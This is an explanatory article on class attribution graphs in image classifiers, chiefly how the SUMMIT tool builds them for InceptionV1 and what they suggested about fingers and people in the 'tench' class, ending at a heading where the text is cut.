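# Attribution graphs from output classes to internal subnetworks in neural networks

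## Channels, activations and the graph of a class

An attribution graph maps part of a neural network. Its nodes are some of the network's internal units, and its edges are connections between those units that lead to one output, such as the label "tench" (a yellow-brown fish) that a classifier gives a photograph. Training sets the network's millions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. Researchers draw attribution graphs to work out what the network detects in its input and how it combines these detections.

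*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "attribution graph" and a tool, also called SUMMIT, that draws one graph for each class an image classifier can choose. Such a class attribution graph shows the units and connections that the network uses most across hundreds of images of the class. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the same term to prompt attribution graphs, which show the features and connections that lead to a language model's output on one input. The two kinds of graph support different conclusions, since a unit in a class graph may be inactive for any particular image, while a feature in a prompt graph contributed to that output but may play no part in the next.

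### From pixels to class scores

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the kind used in most of the early work, passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer has many filters, which are small windows of learned weights that slide across the grid. At every position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero. Each filter thus produces a new grid, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. For example, a filter for vertical edges gives high values along a door frame and zeros on the blank wall next to it.

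A filter and its output grid together form a channel. The grid is the channel's activation map, and each number in it is an activation. Many papers call a channel a neuron, while others use "neuron" for a single position in the map. The next layer's filters run over all the channels of the previous layer, so a later channel can combine several earlier ones, such as edges into a curve, or fur and curves into a dog's ear. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small region.

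Much of the work on class graphs uses InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet. After a few ordinary convolutions, the network has nine modules, each of which runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs. Interpretability researchers treat the outputs of these modules as the network's main layers and call them mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. The number of channels grows from 256 in the first of these layers to 1,024 in the last, while the size of each channel's map shrinks from 28 by 28 positions to 7 by 7. The nine layers have 5,488 channels in total, which are the candidates for nodes in a class graph.

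The network was trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The correct label is among InceptionV1's top five predictions for 89.5% of images.

The last steps are simple, which turns out to be useful. The network averages each of the 1,024 maps of mixed5b into a single number and multiplies these numbers by weights, one for every pair of channel and class (about a million in all). The sum for a class is its class score:

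$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\bar a_k$$

Here $\bar a_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$, $w_{ck}$ is the weight from that channel to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

### What a channel responds to

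A name like "mixed4a, channel 143" doesn't describe what the channel responds to, so a graph's nodes need more informative labels. Feature visualisation can provide them. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start with an image of random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the channel's activation, and change the pixels in the direction that raises it. They repeat these steps 2,560 times. Without further constraints, this method produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers usually prevent this by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns that still activate the channel after such changes.

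The other way is to run real photographs through the network and keep the patches that activate the channel most, called its dataset examples. Everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation, which gives a causal link, but the image shows one extreme case and may miss others. Real photographs show more variety, but they also include whatever tends to appear alongside the feature that activates the channel.

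Channel 143 of mixed4a shows why people use both synthesised images and dataset examples. Its first synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture. Summit shows both kinds of picture for each node. Later experiments have tested how much such pictures help people.

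Some channels cannot be given a single label. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded that these do not share some subtle visual property, because the synthesised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things. They call such units polysemantic. Polysemantic units make the edges of a graph harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the edge between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

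Polysemantic units seem to be more than an accident of training. In mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a channel that responds only to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several channels that otherwise respond mainly to dogs. They call this superposition and explain that it saves channels, because cars and dogs rarely appear together and the network can store both in the same channels and still tell them apart later. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of a small language model whose neurons each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* calls uninterpretable neurons a serious roadblock and proposes breaking groups of neurons down into learned features instead. The nodes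 of the 2025 prompt graphs are features of this kind.

### Active, influential, or effective

The word "attribution" covers at least three different measurements. Only one of them comes close to showing that the network uses a channel in the graph for "sheepdog" to recognise sheepdogs.

- Activation: how strongly the channel responds to images of the class.
- Influence: how much signal the channel passes to a channel in the next layer. Summit takes the largest value that the one contributes to the other.
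- Effect on the class score: how much the score changes when someone alters the channel, for instance by ablation, which means setting it to zero or to some other fixed value.

A made-up example with two channels of mixed5b shows that the most active channel need not contribute most to a class score. On some photograph, channel A has an average activation of 10 and channel B has 2. The weight from A to "sheepdog" is 0.1, and the weight from B is 3. A therefore contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the score, and B contributes 2 × 3 = 6. A is five times as active as B, so it comes first in a list of the most active channels, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1, compared with 6 for B. If A's weight were −0.1, A would still come first in the list, but ablating it would raise the score.

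Strong influence on a later channel does not make a channel important to the class either. If a channel in mixed5a supplies nearly all of A's activation, the edge between them is strong, but through A the earlier channel can affect "sheepdog" only as much as A does, which is very little.

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a channel that adds the same amount to the scores for "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" doesn't change their probabilities relative to each other. A class can also become more probable because the scores of other classes fall.

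The arithmetic above is exact only for mixed5b, because nothing but averaging and weighted sums lies between that layer and the class scores. For earlier layers, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) approximates an activation's effect on a class score by multiplying the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises. This can be badly off. Suppose a pooling step receives the values 5 and 4.9 and outputs the larger. The output's gradient is 1 for the 5 and 0 for the 4.9, so the approximation predicts that deleting the 5 would lower the output by 5. The output would actually fall by only 0.1, because the step would output 4.9 instead.

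The approximation comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they saw no clearly right method of attribution and some reason to think that all the existing ones were slightly wrong. They were more confident about attribution between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. This gives some support to Summit's edges, which connect neighbouring layers, but not to the longer route from a channel in mixed4a to the score for "tench".

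These estimates can still lead to correct predictions. Carter and colleagues noticed a pattern of activations that seemed to represent both the red stitching on baseballs and the teeth and pink mouths of sharks. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches found this way on 1,000 training images each, and the answer changed to the intended class in about two in five cases. This tests the effect on the output, which inspection alone does not. But a pasted baseball changes many channels at once, so the experiment cannot show how much any single channel contributed to the new answer.

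In real networks, too, the most active channels are not always the ones that most affect the output. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examines the channels of ResNet-101, another ImageNet classifier, on a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog. The most active channel responded to balls, and the second most active responded to dogs' heads. When the channels were ranked by their estimated contribution to the prediction, the ball channel dropped out of the top five, which now included channels for ears, heads and white stripes with dark borders. The stripe channel was puzzling until further photographs showed that sheepdogs often have a white stripe between their dark eyes. This is one photograph, and the estimate is again built from activations and gradients, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

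### What came before Summit

People were drawing networks as graphs well before 2019. CNNVis, described by Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated each neuron's average activation on every class and grouped neurons with similar averages into clusters, which became the nodes of the graph. The edges showed the learned weights between clusters, with positive and negative weights kept separate so that they would not cancel out. The interface already let users size neurons by their contribution to the final result instead of their activation.

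CNNVis was made for people building networks. In its best case study, an expert used it to fix a network whose training had stalled on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The graph showed that nearly all the network's weights were negative, and that in the higher layers more and more neurons had zero activation on every class. This explained the failure, because ReLU turns negative sums into zeros and a neuron stuck at zero stops learning. The expert added a normalisation step before each ReLU, and the network then trained to an error of 9.43%.

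The sheepdog analysis belongs to AEVis, a tool for studying adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered almost invisibly so that the network misclassifies them. AEVis extracts a "datapath", the smallest set of channels that would by itself preserve the prediction. Formally, it looks for the subset $N_s$ that minimises

$$(p(x) - p(x; N_s))^2 + \lambda\,|N_s|^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the full network's prediction for image $x$, $p(x; N_s)$ is the prediction from the subset alone, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size. Trying every subset is hopeless, so AEVis treats one layer at a time and lets each channel be partly in and partly out, which makes the problem tractable. It then compares the datapath of a normal image with that of its altered twin to find where they part. For a set of pandas that the network no longer recognised, Liu and colleagues traced the error to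 a channel for panda ears that had stopped responding, after which a later channel for panda faces failed too.

Hundreds of channels per layer are too many to look at, and many of them are active together, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* merged them into a handful of groups using matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few recurring patterns. The groups depend on whether the factorisation has to reproduce the activations, the gradients or the attributions. The paper also tried to make the groups of one layer combine naturally into those of the next, which would give something like a graph, but it expressed doubt that its formula for this was the best one. The groups are also specific to one image, so each new image needs a new set.

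Hohman and colleagues set out to show how a network represents a class as a whole. They argued that most explanations of image classifiers concern a single image or a single neuron, and so "can easily miss a bigger picture". Any one photograph contains things unrelated to its class and leaves out others that are relevant. For example, an expert who worked on AEVis said that the datapath for a close-up of a panda's face will probably not include the channel for panda bodies. To find out what is typical of pandas, a user would have to compare explanations of many photographs by hand.

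The earlier tools did not remove that work. According to Hohman and colleagues, CNNVis did not scale to large datasets with many classes, and it was unclear whether the optimisation in AEVis, demonstrated on single images and small sets, could handle all of ImageNet. Carter and colleagues' activation atlases drew on a million images and could be filtered by class. The atlas of one middle layer, filtered for "fireboat", has separate regions for windows, cranes and water. But an atlas covers one layer at a time and cannot link its regions to those of the next, so the reader must guess how the network combines the windows, cranes and water.

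## How Summit builds a class attribution graph

For each photograph of a class, Summit records which channels respond most strongly in each layer, and which channels of the previous layer contribute most to each channel. It then adds up these records over all photographs of the class to produce two tables of counts, one for nodes and one for edges. A ranking algorithm then selects the small part of the network that Summit draws.

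Hohman and colleagues ran this procedure on InceptionV1 with the full ImageNet training set, about 1,280 photographs per class. They group the photographs by ImageNet label rather than by the network's prediction, so the graph for "tench" also draws on tench photographs that the network misclassified. The copy of the network they load has 508 channels in mixed4a instead of the published 512, which leaves 5,484 candidate nodes.

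### Counting active channels

The first step shrinks each activation map to its largest value. If $a_{nj}(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $j$ at position $(x,y)$ on photograph $n$, Summit keeps

$$z_{nj} = \max_{x,y}\, a_{nj}(x,y)$$

and discards the rest of the map. Hohman and colleagues prefer the maximum to the average because they treat a channel as a rough stand-in for a concept and want to know how strongly the concept is present. A dog's ear may fill only a few positions in the map, and averaging over all the others would make a clear response look weak.

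In the last layer, though, ranking channels by their maximum activation can put them in the wrong order, because the class score depends on their averages. For example, each channel map in mixed5b has 49 positions. If one channel has a single activation of 20 and zeros elsewhere, and another has an activation of 2 at every position, Summit ranks the first far above the second. But the first channel's average is about 0.4, so if both have the same weight to the class, it contributes about a fifth as much to the score.

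In the second step, Summit selects the channels in each layer that count as active for each photograph. It then builds a table whose entry $A_{cj}$ is the number of photographs of class $c$ for which channel $j$ counted as active.

Hohman and colleagues describe two ways of making the cut. Method 1 takes a fixed number of channels, those with the highest maxima. Method 2 first turns the maxima into shares of the layer's total for that photograph,

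$$z'_{nj} = \frac{z_{nj}}{\sum_k z_{nk}}$$

and then takes channels from the top of the list until their combined share passes a threshold. A small made-up layer with five channels and three photographs shows the difference. The table gives each channel's maximum.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Photograph 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Photograph 3 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

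If Method 1 takes the top two channels for each photograph, it records A and B on the first, B and C on the second, and A and B on the third. The counts are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. B has the highest count, although its value on the third photograph is only 3, compared with 14 for A. The method counts B there only because it has to take two channels.

Each photograph's maxima add up to 20. With a threshold of 60%, Method 2 selects A (40%) and B (25%) on the first photograph, B (45%) and C (20%) on the second, and only A on the third, because A's 70% passes the threshold by itself. The counts are A 2, B 2 and C 1, so B no longer has the highest count alone. Method 2 also handles the opposite case, in which many channels respond about equally and keeping a fixed number would cut the list off arbitrarily.

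Summit uses Method 2 for activations because Hohman and colleagues noticed that the maxima often follow a power law, with a few very high values and a long tail of low ones. They set the threshold at 3% of the total activation, not 3% of the channels, so the number of channels selected depends on the layer's width and how uneven the values are. For example, if the strongest channels in a layer have five times the average value, two are enough to pass 3% in mixed3a, which has 256 channels, while seven are needed in mixed5b, which has 1,024.

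The paper's formula for the stopping rule does not match its verbal description. In the description, Summit records channels until their combined share exceeds the threshold, so it includes the channel that crosses the threshold. The formula takes the largest number of channels whose combined share is at most the threshold, which leaves that channel out. Under the formula, the example would give 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the third photograph would add nothing because A alone is already over 60%. The authors probably intended the verbal description, since they introduced Method 2 partly to deal with photographs in which one channel dominates.

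The printed formula for the shares also contains a slip. It divides by the sum of one channel's values over all photographs, but the text calls for the sum over all channels on one photograph, as in the version above. Hohman's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability* (2020), repeats both formulas unchanged. Implementing the printed version would produce different graphs. The program itself probably follows the text, because dividing by a channel's total over all of ImageNet would lower the values of channels that respond strongly to everything, and such channels caused enough trouble in Summit that several had to be removed by hand.

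### Counting influential inputs

The activation counts show which channels respond to a class, but not what made them respond. For this, Summit takes the convolution apart. Before ReLU, and leaving aside a constant, the output map $Y_j$ of channel $j$ is a sum with one term for each channel of the previous layer:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

Here $X_i$ is the activation map of the earlier channel $i$, $K_i^{(j)}$ is the slice of filter $j$ that reads from that channel, and the star stands for sliding the slice across the map, multiplying and adding. Each term is therefore a map of its own, which shows how much channel $i$ adds to channel $j$ at every position. Summit reduces this map to its largest value and calls that the influence of $i$ on $j$:

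$$L_{ij} = \max_{x,y}\,\big(X_i * K_i^{(j)}\big)(x,y)$$

The terms add up exactly to the channel's output before ReLU, so information is lost only when Summit takes each input's maximum over positions. Suppose a dog-head channel has three inputs: fur, ears and grass. At one position they contribute 4, 3 and −6, and at another 1, 5 and −1. The influences are then 4 for fur, 5 for ears and −1 for grass. Grass ranks last, although it changed the result at the first position more than either of the other inputs did.

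Activations after ReLU cannot be negative, so an input whose weights to a channel are all negative cannot have a positive influence. Summit's edges therefore show what excites a channel, but almost never what suppresses it. If the network uses grass as evidence against dogs, the graph cannot show this. The earlier CNNVis displayed negative weights separately.

Hohman and colleagues mention other ways to reduce the map to a number, such as summing its values or taking the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). They chose the maximum because it reflects how strongly a feature such as a dog's ear is expressed, whereas a sum might reflect how many ears there are. The maximum also matches how they treat activations. Their script for this step, *influence.py*, still contains earlier versions as comments, including one that sums the positive values and another that uses the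 Frobenius norm, which would have counted strong negative contributions. The paper doesn't compare the graphs that these measures produce, so it is hard to know how much the choice matters.

To save computation, the script also moves the filter three positions at a time in each direction, so for a map of 14 by 14 positions it calculates the contribution at 25 positions instead of 196. It can therefore miss a sharp peak between the sampled positions. Over hundreds of photographs, these misses may well even out for most channels, since the peak falls in a different place each time.

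For each photograph and each channel $j$, Summit then adds one to the edge counts $I_{cij}$ of the five earlier channels with the most influence on $j$. Hohman and colleagues use a fixed number here (Method 1) because the influence values followed a power law less often than the activations did.

Every channel receives its five points on every photograph, whether or not it responded to that photograph. With 1,280 photographs, each channel's incoming edges total 6,400 points, or somewhat fewer if the class has fewer photographs. A channel for car wheels that responds to no picture of a tench therefore has as much incoming weight in the "tench" table as a channel for fish scales. Summit has to use the activation counts to distinguish them.

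In each InceptionV1 module, the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters read from a bottleneck rather than directly from the previous layer. The bottleneck is an intermediate layer that compresses the previous layer's output into fewer channels. A signal from mixed4a therefore takes two hops to reach one of these filters in mixed4b. *influence.py* counts each hop separately, using the top five inputs to each bottleneck channel and the top five bottleneck channels for each filter.

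The bottleneck channels don't appear in the graph, so Summit has to merge the two hops into one edge, weighted by the smaller of the two counts. For example, if a channel in mixed4a is a top input to a bottleneck channel on 300 photographs, and that bottleneck channel is a top input to a channel in mixed4b on 120, the merged edge gets a weight of 120.

That is the largest number of photographs that could have involved both hops. The true number may be much smaller, even zero, because the 300 and the 120 photographs, out of 1,280, need not overlap. An edge can therefore represent a route that didn't occur in any single photograph. The same is true of longer paths through the finished graph, because their edges may come from different photographs of the class.

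It is less clear what happens when several bottleneck channels link the same pair. Hohman and colleagues remark that their rule makes the edge weights maximal, which suggests that Summit keeps only the best route. The script also has a function that sums counts over several routes, but none of its active code calls that function.

### Ranking channels with PageRank

At this point the graph of a class has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand edges, far too many to look at. Summit shrinks it by using Personalised PageRank to choose which channels to keep, so that the choice depends on the edges as well as the activation counts.

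PageRank is an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. It models a walker who moves from page to page by following links at random. Apache MADlib's *PageRank*, the documentation of a database library, describes the result as the likelihood that the walker will arrive at each page. Pages score highly if many links lead to them, especially from other high-scoring pages. At each step, the walker may also jump to another page instead of following a link. Ordinary PageRank makes every page an equally likely destination for a jump, while the personalised form lets the user set the probabilities.

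In Summit, the pages are channels and the links are edges. The edge counts determine which link the walker is likely to follow. After a jump, the walker is more likely to land on channels with higher activation counts, which are the ones most often active for the class. Before running the algorithm, Summit divides each activation count by the highest count in its layer, so that every layer has values between 0 and 1.

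Summit runs PageRank with NetworkX, a Python library. The update rule comes from Hagberg and Liu's *Source code for networkx.algorithms.link_analysis.pagerank_alg*. If $r_i$ is the current score of node $i$, the new score of node $j$ is

$$r'_j = (1-\alpha)\,p_j + \alpha \sum_i r_i\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}} + \alpha\, d\, p_j$$

The damping factor $\alpha$ is the probability of following a link, $p_j$ is the probability of landing on $j$ after a jump, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$. The fraction is the share of $i$'s outgoing weight that goes to $j$. The last term handles nodes with no outgoing edges, whose combined score is $d$. A walker who reaches one of these nodes has to jump.

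A made-up graph for "sheepdog" has two channels in an earlier layer, fur and grass, and two in a later one, dog head and lawn. For each of 100 photographs, only the most influential input to each later channel counts. Fur is the top input to dog head on 90 photographs and to lawn on 30. Grass is the top input to dog head on 10 and to lawn on 70. Fur therefore passes 90/120 = 75% of its score to dog head and 25% to lawn, while grass passes 12.5% to dog head and 87.5% to lawn.

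The activation counts are 80 for fur, 20 for grass, 60 for dog head and 15 for lawn. Dividing each count by the highest in its layer gives 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.25. NetworkX then rescales these values to add up to 1, which gives jump probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1.

All four nodes start with a score of 0.25. With a damping factor of 0.85, the first update gives dog head

$$0.15 \times 0.4 + 0.85 \times (0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125) + 0.85 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.416$$

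The 0.5 in the last term is the combined score of dog head and lawn, which have no outgoing edges. The table shows the other nodes and the values that all the scores settle on after more updates.

| | Jump probability | Start | After one update | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.230 | 0.281 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| Dog head | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.467 |
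| Lawn | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.297 | 0.182 |

Lawn has 20% of its layer's total activation count, but PageRank gives it 28% of the layer's total score because it has as much incoming weight as dog head, although it is active on far fewer photographs. In the first layer, fur still has four times the score of grass, as in the activation counts, because nodes there have no incoming edges and the walker can reach them only by jumping.

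In this example, the walker moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a channel gets credit only for the channels that feed into it. If the edges pointed the other way, an earlier channel would score higher for feeding important later ones, which seems better suited to a graph that is supposed to lead to a prediction. Grass would then rise from 20% to 21% of its layer's score, and lawn would fall back to 20% of its own layer's score.

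Hohman and colleagues describe the edges as running from earlier to later channels. But they also say they rescale the activation counts layer by layer because the first and last layers have only one neighbouring layer each and would otherwise get scores that are too small. This explanation does not fit a one-way graph very well, since the last layer in the example has 65% of the total score. It fits better if the walker can move along edges in both directions, as NetworkX allows in any undirected graph. The paper does not make clear which kind of graph was used, and it doesn't give the damping factor, which is 0.85 by default in NetworkX.

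Hohman and colleagues report running PageRank for 100 iterations, which is also the default maximum in Hagberg and Liu's code. That code stops earlier once the scores barely change. For a graph of 5,484 nodes and a damping factor of 0.85, the default settings guarantee that it stops within 40 iterations, so 100 is probably a limit that Summit never reached.

In the final step, Summit uses Method 2 again. In each layer separately, it takes the channels with the highest PageRank scores until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total. These channels and the edges between them form the class attribution graph. In the toy example, this would leave only fur and dog head, with an edge between them.

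### Cost and interface

Finding the active channels requires only running each photograph through the network once. Measuring influence takes more computation. Between a layer with 100 channels and the next with 200, the network needs only 200 summed maps, but Summit has to calculate the 20,000 separate terms that make them up. PageRank then takes about 30 seconds per class.

Hohman and colleagues computed everything needed for all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours, on a workstation with eight GPUs, 80 processor cores and 504 gigabytes of memory. A single class takes a few minutes on one GPU. Users don't have to repeat the computation, because the interface runs in a web browser and loads the finished graphs.

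Summit's interface has three parts. One is a map of all 1,000 classes that places classes close together if they activate similar channels. Summit makes one map per layer by treating each class's activation counts as coordinates and reducing them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. Users can click through the layers to see how classes move relative to one another. Below the map is a list of classes, sorted by how similar their activation counts are to those of the selected class. For each class, the list also shows the network's accuracy and the distribution of its predicted probabilities.

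The graph takes up most of the screen. Summit puts mixed5b at the top and mixed3a at the bottom, with one row per layer, and draws each channel as its feature visualisation. Larger pictures mean higher activation counts, and thicker lines mean higher influence counts. When the user points at a channel, Summit highlights its edges and shows ten dataset examples next to it. Moving the pointer across the picture shows four more synthesised images of the same channel. A slider removes channels with low activation counts when the graph is too crowded.

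PageRank decides which channels enter the graph, but the graph doesn't display the PageRank scores. A channel with a small picture may have been included mainly because of its edges. Dragging the slider removes such channels first.

Hohman and colleagues suggest that the number of channels in a row roughly indicates how many features the network needs to represent the class at that layer. This is reasonable when comparing two classes in the same layer. It is riskier when comparing layers of one class, because wider layers get more nodes even if their scores are equally uneven. A graph that gets broader towards the top may therefore only be due to the network's design. For example, if the top channels have five times the average PageRank score, a cut-off of 7.5% selects four channels in mixed3a and 16 in mixed5b.

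### What the procedure leaves out

Summit doesn't measure any channel's effect on the class score, and it doesn't use the weights from mixed5b to the classes. The class only determines which photographs Summit analyses, and any other set of 1,280 photographs would also produce a graph. A channel can therefore appear at the top of the graph for "sheepdog" simply because sheepdog photographs tend to contain whatever it detects. Finding out whether the channel affects the sheepdog score requires a test such as ablation.

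Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on the best way to calculate attribution, and suggest that relevance scores could replace activations as the starting point. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes these scores by passing the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer according to their contributions. This would tie the node counts to the class score. The edges would still need a new measure, because the current one, influence on the next channel, doesn't depend on the class score either.

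Summit also doesn't compare a class with the others, so a channel that is active for every class can enter every graph. Suppose that Summit counts one channel on 90% of tench photographs and 88% of all photographs, and another on 40% of tench photographs and 1% of all photographs. The second channel is far more informative about tench, but the first gets more than twice the count.

Hohman and colleagues found five channels that responded to meaningless features regardless of the photograph: channels 67 and 190 of mixed3a, and channels 390, 399 and 412 of mixed3b. Channel 67, for example, responds to the frame of the image. After inspecting more than 100 classes by hand and checking all classes by computer, they excluded these channels and regenerated all the graphs. They note that Summit has no automatic way to judge whether a channel responds to something meaningful. This check would not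 have removed channels that respond to something meaningful but very common, such as a blurred background.

*influence.py* also seems to exclude the wrong channels. The script looks up the excluded channels of the receiving layer, but removes those numbers from the sending layer's channels. When it counts the inputs to mixed3b, it tries to remove channels 390, 399 and 412 from mixed3a, which has only 256 channels, and fails to remove channel 67. A later step can still delete channel 67 from the graph, but by then it may have displaced a more interesting channel from the top five.

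Summit stores only counts, so it doesn't record how strong each response was. In the first example, A got one point each for its 14 and its 8. The counts also don't record which channels were active together. If half the photographs in a class show an animal's face and the other half its whole body, the graph shows the face channels and the body channels side by side, without indicating that they come from different photographs.

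The graph depends on three thresholds (3%, the top five and 7.5%), which Hohman and colleagues chose after looking at how the values were distributed. They say the thresholds matter little with enough data because they saw few differences in their tests as the number of images grew, but they give no figures. More photographs make the counts less noisy but can't remove a difference caused by the rule itself. If each of the three photographs in the first example appeared a thousand times, Method 1 would give B 3,000 points and A 2,000, while Method 2 would give both 2,000. Similarly, a cut-off of 15% instead of 7.5% produces a larger graph however many photographs there are.

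The method should carry over easily to other networks in which each layer feeds only the next, such as VGG, an older and simpler image classifier. ResNets are harder because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the following layers and add it back in later. A graph with edges only between neighbouring layers would miss these connections. Hohman and colleagues propose drawing them as additional edges.

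## What Summit's graphs showed about an image classifier

Hohman and colleagues made several discoveries about InceptionV1 by browsing Summit's graphs and class maps. They noticed something unexpected, suggested an explanation, and sometimes checked whether it fit the training photographs. They never tested an explanation by altering the network or a photograph, so their evidence is observational.

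### Hands in the tench graph

The early layers of the graph for "tench" contain many channels that respond to fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. The first channels for fish and scales appear in mixed4d, the sixth of the nine layers. These respond only to the body of the fish, and Hohman and colleagues found no channels for its eyes, face or fins. One channel responds to hands holding fish, and its inputs include channels the researchers labelled "scales", "person" and "fish".

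Many of the dataset examples showed fingers around a fish, so Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs. Most show a person holding a tench, presumably just after catching it. The researchers concluded that the network represents the tench class by combining people detectors with detectors for a brown fish body and scales.

The photographs confirm that people often appear with tench, but not that the network uses the people to recognise tench. The same hand channels would appear in the graph even if the network recognised tench by their scales alone and used those channels only for other classes.

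Hohman and colleagues then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. As they expected, its graph had no people detectors. But this doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because if the photographs contain no people, the people channels will stay inactive whether or not the network would use them as evidence.

The lionfish graph also had few channels for parts of fish and many for textures, such as stripes and quills. Near the end of the network, these fed into a channel that responded to orange fish in water. Hohman and colleagues inferred that the network represents a lionfish as a striped body in water with long, thin quills, but they did not report checking this further.

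ImageNet often shows other fish with people too, not just tench. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked experts to examine ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from the training set. People appear in 61.6% of the photographs of tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar, compared with 6.7% across all wild animals. A hand in a photograph is therefore good evidence of a fish that anglers like to catch, but much weaker evidence that the fish is a tench rather than a salmon.

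### Do other networks use the hands?

The best independent support comes from BagNets, image classifiers whose decisions are easier to trace. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced them. A BagNet scores each small patch of a photograph separately and averages the results. The patches are at most 33 pixels wide, and the photograph is 224. Because the class score is an average, we can see exactly how much each patch adds to it.

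Brendel and Bethge searched the validation photographs for the patches that scored highest for each class. For "tench", these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, so fingers do raise the tench score in a BagNet. This doesn't prove that they do so in InceptionV1, but there is some reason to expect it. When Brendel and Bethge covered the patches that mattered most to BagNets, four ordinary networks also became less confident in their predictions. InceptionV1 was not among the four, and the test was not specific to tench.

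*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) found a similar association in ResNet-101. It used TCAV, which finds the direction in which a concept shifts the network's activations, then measures how often a small shift in that direction would raise a class score. The concept "human face" was highly relevant to the class "tench". Because this agreed with Summit's result on a different network, the paper suggested that the association came from the training photographs rather than the architecture.

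*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) started with photographs of other things and searched for limited pixel changes that would make a classifier label them as tench. Human fingers or even faces appeared in some of the resulting images. This is stronger evidence of what the classifier relies on than a graph is, because the search favours whatever raises the probability of "tench". But the classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, and such training may also change which features a network relies on.

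*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also produced faces and hands, using a method that relies on an image generator. This is weaker support than it seems, because the generator may itself have learned that tench appear with anglers and may add the hands for that reason.

If a network relies on people to recognise tench, it should do worse in photographs without them. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet classifier in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), using new photographs from Google Images. The classifier recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in a net and 35 of 40 underwater. So it can recognise a tench without a person, and "tench without people" describes its weakness too broadly.

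The classifier may not even be worse at recognising tench underwater. If held and underwater tench were equally easy to recognise, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more in about one in 18 such comparisons. Underwater photographs also differ in colour and sharpness, so the missing hands may not have caused the errors. A better test would remove the hands from a photograph without changing the fish.

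Together, these studies make it likely that ImageNet classifiers often use hands and faces as evidence for "tench", but they don't show that the classifiers need them to predict that class. None of the studies tested the channels in Summit's graph.

More recent models may rely on other parts of the scene. *SpurLens* (2025) searched for objects whose presence made five language models that accept images better at recognising each class. For "tench", the objects that helped most were nets, docks, reeds and fishing rods, depending on the model. The effect ranged from about 5 percentage points in GPT-4o mini to 22 in Llama 3.2. But SpurLens only tests candidates listed by GPT-4, so it can miss other cues.

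### Horsecarts, bears and drums

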